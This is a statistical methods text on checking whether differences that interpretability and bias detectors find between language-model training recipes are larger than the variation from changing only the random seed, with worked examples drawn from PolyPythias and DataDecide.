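| Information that a probe can read | Usually, for common linguistic properties | Train a new probe on each model and compare the scores |
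| Direction of a feature | Not in raw coordinates | Align the models first, or compare angles between features within each model |
| Individual autoencoder feature | Often not, even on the same model | Fit several autoencoders per model and compare the features or subspaces that recur |
| Location of a head | Only roughly | Search every layer for a head with the same function |
| Existence of a circuit | Often, but some runs lack it | Test each run and report how many have it |

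Trott acknowledges that generalisation is hard to study because most models come without extra seeds or checkpoints, and that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones. He argues that the question is still important, and that researchers can already use suites such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Not every study needs both seeds and checkpoints. Comparing the positions of heads, for example, requires several seeds but no intermediate checkpoints.

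This is a good answer to anyone who wants to make general claims about models. It helps less with a variant that exists as a single run, because its σ still has to come from another recipe. Someone who only wants to understand that one model doesn't need more seeds, and Trott accepts that generalisation isn't a concern in that case.

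## How to test a detector's finding against seed variation

Changing only the seed alters a model's answers, its bias scores and the features that interpretability tools find in it. A difference between a variant and its baseline therefore means little until the researcher knows how large a difference the same detector reports between two runs of one recipe. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the readout, which is the number that the detector will give for each model or pair of models, before looking at the variant.
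2. Run the detector on same-recipe pairs to see what it reports when there is no recipe difference to find.
3. Run it on the variant in exactly the same way.
4. Compare the variant's result with the spread of the same-recipe results.
5. Confirm the finding on runs that played no part in discovering it.

The second step is best done early. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks interpreting differences between single runs of different recipes before they retrained one recipe with new seeds. Its three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any single-run effect they had measured. This control invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

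### Why the training run is the unit of analysis

A claim about a training recipe is about what happens when someone trains a new model with it, so each training run provides one observation, however many questions the researcher asks the finished model. Counting the questions as separate runs is called pseudoreplication. It is like measuring one patient's blood pressure a thousand times and reporting a trial with a thousand patients.

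*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained in small grid worlds, separates four sources of variation: the training seed, the difficulty of each test map, the way some seeds find particular maps easier, and chance in each evaluation. For a language model, prompts take the place of maps. With n_s seeds, n_p prompts and n_r evaluations of each prompt, the average score has a variance of

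σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_prompt/n_p + σ²_seed×prompt/(n_s n_p) + σ²_noise/(n_s n_p n_r).

More prompts shrink every term except the first, which depends only on the number of seeds.

Suppose a detector's score is the percentage of prompts on which a model shows some behaviour. The average is 60 per cent and σ is 2 points. A researcher compares two runs of the same recipe, but calculates the standard error from the prompts alone. If the noise from the prompts is independent in the two models, the results are:

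| Prompts per model | Actual standard deviation of the gap | Standard error from prompts alone | Same-recipe pairs called different at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 2.2 points | 23% |
| 10,000 | 2.9 points | 0.7 points | 64% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 points | 0.2 points | 88% |

Adding prompts makes the mistake worse, because the error bar shrinks towards zero while the gap between the runs stays about the same size.

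Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found the same problem in simulations. When seeds strongly affected the results, 95 per cent intervals based only on test items contained the true difference between two training methods about 53 per cent of the time. Increasing the runs per method from two to twelve did not help, because the intervals became narrower as the estimates improved. They point out that these intervals are valid for testing whether two particular trained models differ. This is the difference claim, and a researcher testing it does need more prompts.

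Extra checkpoints don't count as extra runs either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats each seed's run as the unit of replication and its checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run. By the same reasoning, the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model show how that model developed, but together they count as only one observation of its training recipe.

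### Fixing the readout

The readout has to work on runs the researcher has not yet examined, which rules out some natural choices. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51M model with six seeds on a task that included retrieving a codeword from earlier in the text. All six runs learned to do it, but with different attention heads. In one run, disabling four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent. In the same run, disabling the last-two-layer heads that Xu had identified in another run left accuracy at 84 per cent. A readout defined as "the effect of disabling these four heads" could report a large difference between two runs that can both do the task.

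Xu solved this by fixing the procedure for finding the heads, which ranks them by how varied their outputs become during training. In the first run, the selected heads gave the codeword's earlier position 42 to 95 times as much attention as a typical other position. For the other heads in that layer, the ratio was between 2 and 18. A researcher could fix such a procedure and a threshold in advance, then measure how much accuracy the model loses when the selected heads are disabled.

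The plan should also name the prompts, the checkpoint, the number of detector seeds to average over, the direction of difference that would count as a finding, and how failed runs will be treated. Each choice left open gives the researcher another chance to get a striking result by luck. In *Memory or a Clock?*, the researchers fixed the task, the training budget and the seeds in a plan file before any run began. They used three pilot seeds and drew 27 more from a random number generator with a stated starting value, so they could not quietly replace a seed that gave an unwelcome result. In a released suite the seeds already exist, so the equivalent precaution is to list the exact model files beforehand.

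Recording a prediction in advance also makes a disappointing result harder to explain away. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that choosing the best-structured reasoning examples would beat a random selection of the same size by more than 2 points. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, a difference of 0.5 points.

### Same-recipe false-positive rates

A detector's same-recipe false-positive rate is the share of same-recipe pairs in which it reports a difference. These reports count as false positives because the recipe is the same, even though the two models do differ and the detector may have found a real difference between them.

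The ten PolyPythias runs at one size form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent tests because each run appears in nine of them. At 410M, 17 of the 45 pairs include at least one of the two runs with loss spikes, so a detector that responds to failed training could have a false-positive rate of 38 per cent because of those two runs alone. Ten runs provide only five pairs that have no run in common. If the detector reports no difference in any of the five, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten runs are therefore too few to show that a detector rarely raises false alarms, though they can expose one that often does.

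When the detector gives each model a score, the researcher can run a check that takes fewer resources: treat each baseline run in turn as the variant and compare it with the other nine, using the rule planned for the real variant. The share of runs that the rule flags estimates the false-positive rate of the whole procedure, including the statistics.

Some published null tests are easier than this. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compares models with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a direction in each model, and the relative length of the two directions shows whether the feature belongs to both models (0.5) or mainly to one (near 0 or 1). As a null test, the paper applies the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The features that the method reserves for differences all scored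 between 0.492 and 0.506.

Comparing a model with an identical copy shows that the method doesn't find differences where none exist. But two models trained from the same recipe with different seeds have different activations, so this test doesn't estimate the false-positive rate for such pairs. It is a more sensible null for the fine-tuned models that Kassem and colleagues study, because those share their pretraining with the original. Even there, comparing two models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds would be a harder test. Kassem and colleagues also report "false-positive" rates of 40 and 60 per cent for rival methods, but these are rates of misses, since they count the altered models in which a method found nothing useful.

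Running the detector on untrained models can't replace running it on pairs of models trained with the same recipe. Untrained models can show whether a finding depends on training, but not whether it depends on the particular recipe.

Averages over several runs can mislead too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten agents with identical settings, changing only the seeds, and divided them into two groups of five. A t-test between the groups gave p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will always look lopsided, so this one split shows that such errors can occur but not how often.

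### One variant against several baseline runs

Suppose that n baseline runs have a mean score of m and a sample standard deviation of s. If the scores follow a bell curve, a further run of the same recipe has a 95 per cent chance of falling within

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

This is a prediction interval. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and allows for s being an estimate of σ. The square root allows for error in the mean. With ten baseline runs, t is 2.262 and the square root is 1.049, so a variant must lie more than about 2.37 sample standard deviations from the mean to fall outside the interval.

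A confidence interval for the baseline mean is too narrow for judging whether a new run differs from the baseline. With ten baseline runs, the 95% interval extends only 0.72 sample standard deviations to either side of the mean, so about half of all new runs of the same recipe would fall outside it.

A permutation test doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. If the variant differs from the ten baseline runs only in its seed, each of the eleven models is equally likely to have the highest score. The lowest possible one-sided p-value, reached when the variant scores highest, is therefore 1/11, or about 0.09. A p-value of 0.05 would require at least 19 baseline runs.

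| Baseline runs | Distance needed to leave the 95% prediction interval | Smallest one-sided permutation p-value | Effect that one variant run would reveal 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.97 s | 0.25 | 6.5σ |
| 5 | 3.04 s | 0.17 | 4.1σ |
| 10 | 2.37 s | 0.09 | 3.3σ |
| 25 | 2.10 s | 0.04 | 3.0σ |

The prediction interval and the permutation test can lead to different conclusions. A variant that scores four sample standard deviations above the mean of ten baseline runs is well outside the prediction interval, but its permutation p-value is 0.09. The interval gives the stronger result because it relies on the assumption that extreme scores are as rare as in a normal distribution, and ten runs are too few to check that.

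More baseline runs soon stop helping, as the last column shows. Even if σ and the baseline mean were known exactly, a true effect would have to be 2.8σ to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected with a single variant run, because that run has its own seed noise. Only more runs of the variant can average that noise out.

### Several runs in each arm

With three runs in each arm, there are 20 ways to label three of the six models "variant". If every variant run scores above every baseline run, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and the two-sided p-value is 0.10. With five runs in each arm, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, and complete separation gives a two-sided p-value of 2/252, or about 0.008.

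A t-test can give much smaller p-values than a permutation test on the same runs because it assumes the results follow a bell curve. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), Welch's t-test on three runs per arm gives p-values between 0.003 and 0.008, while an exact two-sided permutation test could not go below 0.10. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which compares ways to select pretraining data, also reports t-test p-values below 0.005, but it presents the results as descriptive because each condition has only three seeds. This caution is sensible because if a fifth of runs fail, as in the 410M sample, three runs will include no failures about half the time.

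The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect Δ relative to σ. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the usual approximation is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs per arm.

This treats σ as known. When the researcher has to estimate it from the same few runs, the t distribution gives somewhat larger numbers:

| True effect | Runs per arm, usual approximation | Runs per arm, with the small-sample correction |
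|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 16 | 17 |
| 2σ | 4 | 6 |
| 3σ | 2 | 4 |

The correction matters most for large effects, where the approximation suggests that two runs are enough. The number of seeds needed rises steeply for effects below 1σ. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives 44 seeds per arm for an effect of 0.6σ and about 99 for 0.4σ. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain how to do these calculations for reinforcement learning and warn that the error rates can be inaccurate when scores violate the test's assumptions.

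An effect can be smaller than the range across seeds and still be well established. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a 6.9-point difference between two kinds of training recipe, which is less than the 7.7-point range across their three runs of the same recipe. But they estimated the difference from 15 separately trained models, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0008. The range across single runs indicates roughly how much one model can vary, and an average over many models varies much less.

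Choosing the number of seeds also requires a reliable estimate of σ, which a small pilot can't provide. From their three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to confirm their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, with 90 per cent power. With σ at either end of that interval, the same formula gives 3 seeds or about 400. Knopov and Shvai suggest planning with an upper confidence limit for the pilot's variance, and they advise at least five runs per arm even when the formula gives fewer.

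Pooling runs from different recipes can improve the estimate of σ. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes small language models trained with 16 recipes, each a different combination of settings, using five seeds for one recipe and two for each of the others. Pooling these runs gives an estimate of σ with 19 degrees of freedom, while ten runs of a single recipe give nine. This works only if σ is similar across recipes, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot establish with two seeds per recipe.

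A detector may also find no difference, and sometimes that is the claim that matters, for example when developers say that filtering left other abilities intact. A non-significant result from a few runs doesn't support such a claim. The researcher should instead choose a margin δ below which a difference would be unimportant, then check whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. If the recipes are truly equal, an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence requires about 17 × (σ/δ)² runs per arm, plus one or two for the small-sample correction. Knopov and Shvai applied this to an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs of each. The comparison had roughly a 3 per cent chance of establishing equivalence within the chosen margin, and an 80 per cent chance would have required twelve runs per method.

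### Scanning thousands of features

All these limits assume that the researcher tests one readout. Feature comparisons usually search thousands, and some will look unusual by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. The paper describes a similar result in an untrained BERT model with random weights. Across the model's layers, some components of the activations correlated at p < 0.05 with whether a sentence was positive or negative.

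If a detector compares 10,000 features across ten baseline runs and one variant that differs only in its seed, about 500 features in the variant will fall outside their 95 per cent prediction intervals, and about 900 will be more active than in any baseline run. The detector could easily report a long list of "new" features, many of them with a plausible interpretation.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000005. To pass, a feature in the variant would have to lie about ten sample standard deviations from the baseline mean, and the result would depend entirely on the shape of the bell curve's far tails. A permutation test would need at least 11 runs in each arm to reach the threshold, even for a feature that separated the arms perfectly.

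A better approach is to use different runs for discovery and confirmation. The researcher searches freely in one variant run and one baseline run, writes down the strongest candidate and its expected direction, and measures only that candidate on fresh runs of both recipes. The size of the original search doesn't affect this test, because the fresh runs had no influence on which feature was chosen. Five new runs in each arm can give a two-sided p-value of 0.008 for that feature. That is low enough to test up to six candidates at an overall significance level of 0.05, since 0.05/6 is 0.0083.

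The researcher must confirm the finding on new training runs. Fresh prompts or later checkpoints from the discovery pair would probably show the same feature again, even if it arose by chance from the seeds. The researcher also has to decide in advance how to find the matching feature in each new run, because choosing the best-looking match afterwards would turn the confirmation into another search.

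Effects found by searching usually shrink when retested, because the strongest candidate tends to be one that chance has exaggerated. A comparison planned from the start should shrink much less. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) gives an example with 520M models trained on repeated data. Across six seeds, average loss was 0.524 higher with 16 repetitions than with 8. Six new seeds gave a difference of 0.509, and loss was higher with 16 repetitions for all twelve seeds. The paper rightly reports the combined average of 0.516 as a summary, not as a third experiment. However, most released variants have no new runs available for this kind of retest.

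### The Multi-Bootstrap

Seeds are not always the main source of uncertainty. A bias test with 60 occupations might give a different answer with another 60, however many models take it. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for seeds and test items together. It works as follows:

1. From the runs in each arm, draw a sample of the same size with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all.
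2. Draw a sample of test items in the same way and use it for both arms.
3. Average the scores in each arm and calculate the difference.
4. Repeat this many times. The spread of the differences estimates the uncertainty, and the share with the wrong sign gives a one-sided p-value.

When each variant model is a branch of a baseline model, every draw takes the same seeds in both arms, which keeps each branch with its parent. When the arms consist of separate runs, the seeds are drawn independently. Sellam and colleagues applied both versions to their BERT models, with 25 runs in each arm and 1,000 resamples:

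| Comparison of gender-bias scores | What they resampled | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun-swapped branches minus their parents | Seeds and occupations | −0.162 | 0.001 |
| Models trained on swapped pronouns from scratch minus the branches | Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| The same | Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| The same | Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

The branches were clearly less biased than their parents. Training on swapped pronouns from scratch may or may not have reduced bias further, although resampling only the seeds would have made a further reduction look almost certain.

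These p-values also indicate where more data would help. If the differences follow a bell curve, the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.03 from the seeds and 0.04 from the occupations. With 25 runs per arm already trained, adding occupations to the test would reduce the uncertainty more than training further models, and would take far less compute.

This method is unreliable with few runs. Resampling n runs understates the variance of their mean by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which is a half when n is 2. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai with large seed variation, 95 per cent intervals from a two-level bootstrap of this kind contained the true difference only 84 per cent of the time with two runs per arm, but 94 or 95 per cent of the time with five to eight. When scores on the same item were more strongly correlated between runs, the intervals contained the true difference 73 per cent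 of the time with two runs and 90 per cent with five.

When an arm has only one run, every bootstrap resample of it contains the same model, so the bootstrap assigns that arm no seed variation. Sellam and colleagues recommend treating such a model as fixed, reporting where it falls relative to the arm with repeated runs, and interpreting the result conservatively. For a claim about the single model's recipe, the prediction interval is better than a bootstrap interval around the other arm's mean, because the bootstrap interval leaves out the single model's own seed noise.

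### A blind test

Some detectors produce output that a person has to interpret, such as a list of features with the texts that activate them. An analyst who knows which model is the variant can easily read the documented change into such a list. To prevent this, a colleague can give the runs neutral names, remove configuration files and anything else that reveals the recipe, and ask the analyst to assign each run to a recipe using only the detector.

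With five runs of each recipe, an analyst who guesses has a 1 in 252 chance of sorting them perfectly. Swapping just one variant run with one baseline run makes the result unconvincing, because guessing does at least that well about 10 per cent of the time. Eight runs of each recipe leave more room for error, since guessing would produce one swap or none only 0.5 per cent of the time. With one variant hidden among ten baseline runs, a guess has a 1 in 11 chance of being correct, the same limit as in the permutation test.

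The analyst needs labelled examples to learn what each recipe looks like, and these must come from different runs than the ones in the test. Otherwise the detector might succeed by recognising individual models. If each variant run starts from the same weights as a labelled baseline run, the detector could also match the two by traces of those weights rather than by effects of the training text.

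A blind test should also include cases with no recipe difference. Kassem and colleagues used a language model as a grader and gave it examples of a feature's activity, along with responses produced by strengthening or suppressing the feature. The grader had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning without being told its subject. This guards well against reading the expected answer into the evidence, but every case came from a fine-tuned model, so the test could not expose a grader that finds a theme in any set of examples. Adding pairs that differ only in their seed would test for this, with the analyst or grader deciding for each pair whether the recipes differ. Each run should appear in only one pair, so that a single odd model can't cause several errors.

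Passing such a test is good evidence for the recurrence claim, because the detector has identified the recipe in held-out runs. It does not settle attribution, because the detector may be responding to another difference between the recipes, such as the mix of sources.

### Ten 410M runs and one variant

The PolyPythias runs at 410M show how much a conclusion can depend on how failed runs are treated. The readout here is average accuracy on the four benchmarks where the models beat guessing, standardised across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues don't tabulate the raw scores, so this example uses their regression values, which appear to be fitted scores. The eight runs without loss spikes have values of 0.29 (seed 9), 0.38, 0.39, 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, 0.48 and 0.49. The two runs with loss spikes are much lower, at −0.57 (seed 3) and −2.80 (seed 4). The variant's score of −0.60 is invented for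 this example.

| | All ten runs | Eight runs without loss spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Sample standard deviation | 1.03 | 0.067 |
| 95% prediction interval | −2.45 to 2.45 | 0.25 to 0.59 |
| Position of the variant (−0.60, invented) | 0.6 standard deviations below the mean | 15 standard deviations below the mean |
| One-sided permutation p-value | 2/11 = 0.18 | 1/9 = 0.11 |

The variant falls within the interval computed from all ten runs, but far below the interval computed from only the eight that didn't fail. Neither interval should be taken literally. With two failures among them, the ten scores are far from normally distributed. The eight-run interval is probably too narrow, because fitted scores leave out part of the real variation. Still, even if the true standard deviation of the eight runs were three times the estimate, the variant would be five standard deviations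 below their mean.

The variant's training loss helps to decide between the columns. If the loss had spikes, the variant resembles seed 3, which scored −0.57 with no change of recipe, and there is no reason to attribute the low score to the documented difference. If the loss was smooth, the eight stable runs are the fairer comparison and the low score needs another explanation, which could be the recipe. That conclusion would still rest on one model, with a permutation p-value of 0.11.

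The rule for excluding runs must not depend on the readout. Dropping seeds 3 and 4 because their accuracy was low would narrow the interval and make almost any variant look exceptional. Loss spikes are a better criterion because the researcher can check for them in every run, including the variant, before looking at accuracy.

Treating each baseline run in turn as the variant gives a rough check of both versions. With all ten runs, only seed 4 falls outside the interval calculated from the other nine. Among the eight stable runs, only seed 9 falls outside, although it has no known fault. The false alarm rates of one in ten and one in eight are both above the nominal one in twenty, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance.

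To confirm the finding, the researcher might train five new models with each recipe. If one run in five fails, as in this sample, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will fail. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand how to treat failed runs. One option is to compare accuracy among the runs without loss spikes and report the number of failures for each recipe separately, because a change in the training text might affect both how often training fails and how well the successful models perform.

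## Comparing many data recipes at once with DataDecide

A single variant gives a detector only one documented difference to find. DataDecide offers many more, with 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes and three seeds. At each size, Magnusson and colleagues kept the architecture, settings and number of training tokens the same, so the models differ only in their training text and seed.

DataDecide's creators built the suite to study how developers choose training data. Few developers can afford to train several large models, so they often compare data recipes on small ones. In *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out that some of these methods rely on the recipes ranking in much the same order on small and large models. DataDecide tests this assumption.

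### The 25 recipes

| Group | Recipes | What differs within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, a mixture of common sources | Full; no code; no maths or code; no Reddit; no Flan | Which sources the developers removed |
| Falcon plus Common Crawl web pages | Unfiltered; four filtered versions | Quality classifier and threshold |
| DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus | Original; six versions with further filtering | Quality classifier and threshold |
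| Mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 1.7 | 25%, 50% and 75% DCLM | Proportions |
| Other corpora | C4, Falcon, FineWeb-Pro, FineWeb-Edu, Dolma 1.6++ | Almost everything |

The recipes that remove a source, such as Reddit or Flan (a collection of instructions with answers), are the easiest to interpret. But the number of training tokens is fixed, so a model trained without Reddit is also trained on slightly more text from the other sources.

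The filters use a classifier to score documents and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Some recipes differ only in the threshold, keeping the top 10 or 20 per cent of the same corpus, for example, while others use a different classifier at the same threshold. A filter can change the topic, length and style of the text at once, so a researcher can attribute an effect to the filter but not to any one of these changes.

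With the two pure corpora at either end, the mixtures form a graded series of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent DCLM.

Only the 1B models are certain to have three complete runs. At smaller sizes, Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third seeds at 25 per cent of the compute needed for a 1B model. They estimate compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. By this measure, a full 530M run uses 24 per cent of a 1B run's compute and a full 750M run uses 43 per cent, so the limit should have cut short only the 750M reruns. But they also say that some seeds lack final checkpoints, so it is worth checking which checkpoints exist before planning a test.

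### Decision accuracy

Magnusson and colleagues measure how well small models predict the better of two recipes. They take the average score of the three 1B runs as the correct answer. Decision accuracy is the share of recipe pairs that the small models put in the same order:

decision accuracy = (number of pairs with sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)) / (number of pairs).

Here ŷ is a recipe's predicted score and y is its average score at 1B. Suppose three recipes score 50, 48 and 45 at 1B, and 36, 37 and 33 at the smaller size. The small models rank the first two recipes in the wrong order but get the other two pairs right, so decision accuracy is 67 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent on average.

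The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. Ranking the recipes by the average accuracy of 150M models on ten benchmarks correctly predicted which recipe was better at 1B for about 80 per cent of pairs. This took about 2 per cent of the compute needed to train a 1B model on each recipe. Eight methods that extrapolate from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

How well small models predicted the order of the recipes varied greatly between benchmarks. Very small models predicted it well on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, while HellaSwag needed much larger ones. The choice of score also mattered. Small models solve almost none of the problems in two coding benchmarks, so their accuracy hardly distinguishes the recipes. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that a small model assigned to the correct answer, decision accuracy on these benchmarks rose from about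 chance to 80 per cent. A detector that gives only a yes or no may hide differences between recipes in the same way, so its underlying score is worth recording.

Magnusson and colleagues use the spread of the recipes' average scores and the noise between seeds to explain why some benchmarks are more predictable than others. A benchmark can be predictable because its noise is low, as with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or because the recipes' scores are far apart, as with ARC Easy. *Signal and Noise* supports this with the same models. Across benchmarks, the ratio of spread to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither quantity correlated well on its own.

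The same reasoning gives a simple check for a detector. Suppose a researcher scores one run of every recipe, then scores a second run of every recipe with a new seed. Let σ_R be the standard deviation of the recipes' true averages and σ the seed standard deviation, and assume bell curves for both. The two sets of runs will put a given pair of recipes in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r = σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ²).

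| Recipe spread compared with seed noise (σ_R/σ) | Pairs in the same order under new seeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 86% |

If the recipes' spread were twice the seed noise, one pair in five would switch order even at the same model size. Some of the errors at 150M are therefore probably due to seeds rather than to recipes that work better at one size than another. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that these two causes are hard to tell apart.

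High decision accuracy also doesn't guarantee a good choice of recipe. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how much a decision-maker could lose by relying on various measures of agreement. For pairwise accuracy, the worst possible loss grows with the number of candidates. With 300 pairs and an accuracy of 80 per cent, 60 pairs are in the wrong order. The best recipe appears in only 24 pairs, so all 24 could be wrong, and the small models would then rank it last. Viola calculates the worst case, not how likely it is, and most of the errors may well involve recipes with nearly equal scores. Anyone who uses decision accuracy for a detector should also report how far apart the misordered recipes were.

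### How far apart two recipes must be

At 1B, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy for some recipes on most tasks. Suppose a researcher compares two such recipes, with three runs each. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

2 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 1.63 points.

Six runs in two groups leave four degrees of freedom, for which the 5 per cent threshold of the t distribution is 2.78. The observed averages must therefore differ by at least 2.78 × 1.63, or about 4.5 points. The true difference would have to be about 6 points for the observed difference to have an 80 per cent chance of passing this threshold.

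Pooling the seed variation across all 25 recipes gives 50 degrees of freedom and lowers the threshold to 3.3 points. The threshold may be lower still, because the 2-point figure is the largest of 25 standard deviations, each estimated imprecisely from three runs. If every recipe had the same σ, the largest estimate would be about 1.9σ on average, so a maximum of 2 points would be expected if σ were about 1 point. A pooled test could then distinguish recipes 1.6 points apart. Testing all 300 pairs would still produce about 15 false positives if the recipes were all equivalent, so the researcher should choose the important pairs in advance.

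### Separating recipe variation from seed variation

Before comparing individual recipes, a researcher can ask whether the detector responds to the recipe at all. With three complete runs of each recipe, this takes two numbers: V_within, the variance among the runs of one recipe, averaged over all recipes, and V_between, the variance of the 25 recipe averages. The averages contain some seed noise of their own, which has to come off:

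σ² ≈ V_within, and σ_R² ≈ V_between − V_within/3.

Suppose the recipe averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so do runs of the same recipe. The estimated recipe variance is 4 − 4/3, or 2.67, and the seed variance is 4. The recipe therefore accounts for 40 per cent of the variance among single runs. The usual test statistic, 3 × V_between/V_within, is 3. If recipes made no difference, the statistic would exceed 1.7 only 5 per cent of the time, so this detector responds to something about the recipes. The test doesn't identify which recipes differ or why.

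Some detectors compare two models directly and give no score for a single model. For these, the 1B runs provide 25 same-recipe pairs, one for each recipe, with no run used in more than one pair. If a detector reports no difference in any pair, its false-positive rate is probably below 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The same result on the five PolyPythias pairs would give a limit of 45 per cent.

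*Signal and Noise* adds twenty 1B models, ten that vary only the starting weights and ten that vary only the data order. Benchmarks that were noisy across these runs were also noisy across the last checkpoints of a single run, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. Late checkpoints can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy. The two kinds of noise may still differ in size, and the correlation may not hold for a new detector.

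### Bias across ten seeds and 25 recipes

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured social bias in the ten Pythia models with 410M parameters and in one 1B model, trained from the default seed, for each DataDecide recipe. They used all of CrowS-Pairs, not only its gender pairs, and StereoSet, a similar benchmark with the same kind of score.

For every seed, scores for each bias rose early in training and then changed little. The final overall scores were fairly close across the ten seeds, but scores for some types of bias varied widely. Those for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 46 to 65 per cent. Yahia and colleagues conclude that choosing a favourable seed is not a reliable way to reduce bias.

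With one run per recipe, the spread across recipes includes seed noise. Subtracting the variance across the Pythia seeds gives a rough estimate of how much is left for the recipes to explain:

| Score | Test items | Standard deviation across ten seeds | Standard deviation across 25 recipes | Share of variance left for recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 1,677 | 1.21 | 1.77 | 53% |
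| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 320 | 1.31 | 2.76 | 77% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 508 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 3% |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 3.93 | None |
| StereoSet, overall | 2,106 | 0.84 | 1.14 | 46% |

Changing the seed moved the physical appearance score more than changing the entire training corpus did. This part of the test has only 72 sentence pairs, so each changed answer moves the score by 1.4 points. Gender is the best candidate for a bias that depends on the training data.

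These shares use seed noise estimated from smaller models trained on a different corpus. They also depend on the two failed Pythia runs, seeds 3 and 4, which had the lowest CrowS-Pairs scores. With all ten seeds, the overall CrowS-Pairs variance across recipes is 2.1 times the variance across seeds, a ratio that could easily arise by chance. Without the two failed runs, the seed standard deviation falls from 1.21 to 0.73 and the ratio rises to 6, which is hard to attribute to chance. Which estimate is more suitable depends on whether any of the 25 DataDecide runs had loss spikes.

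Using only the default seed also leaves most of the individual comparisons unresolved. For example, the model trained without Flan scored 0.9 points lower on CrowS-Pairs than the full Dolma model. If σ is 1.21, two runs of the same recipe typically differ by more than that, about 1.7 points. The 95 per cent intervals that Yahia and colleagues give for each recipe reflect only the choice of test items, not variation between seeds.

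Shared baselines can also make chance results look consistent. All four models trained on Dolma with some data removed scored higher than the full Dolma model on physical appearance in CrowS-Pairs and on religion in StereoSet. The four comparisons on each score are not independent, because they all use the same full Dolma run. If the five models differed only by chance, that run would have the lowest score one time in five. The two benchmarks report 14 scores for separate types of bias, so we would expect this pattern in about three of them by chance.

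Answering these questions requires no new training. Every recipe has two more complete 1B runs, and running both benchmarks on those 50 models would give an estimate of σ for 1B models trained on these corpora.

Yahia and colleagues also tested whether models showed more bias on items with a stronger stereotyped association in the training text, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. To measure the association for each item, they counted how often the word for a group appeared within 40 words of the stereotyped term and of its alternative. In OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, the correlation between bias and association was absent before training and consistently positive from step 2,000 onward.

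This is better evidence for attribution than a difference in overall scores, because it connects particular preferences to particular patterns in the text. However, common stereotypes may differ from rare ones in ways these controls miss. DataDecide would allow a stricter test, since its developers released all 25 corpora. If an association is stronger in one corpus than in another, the model trained on the first corpus should show more bias on that item, and the difference should recur with new seeds.

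### Checking for a graded response

A property that comes from DCLM should usually become stronger along the mixture series. The bias scores give a mixed result:

| Share of DCLM | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 56.2 | 57.7 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| StereoSet | 61.0 | 61.8 | 61.4 | 63.5 | 61.9 |

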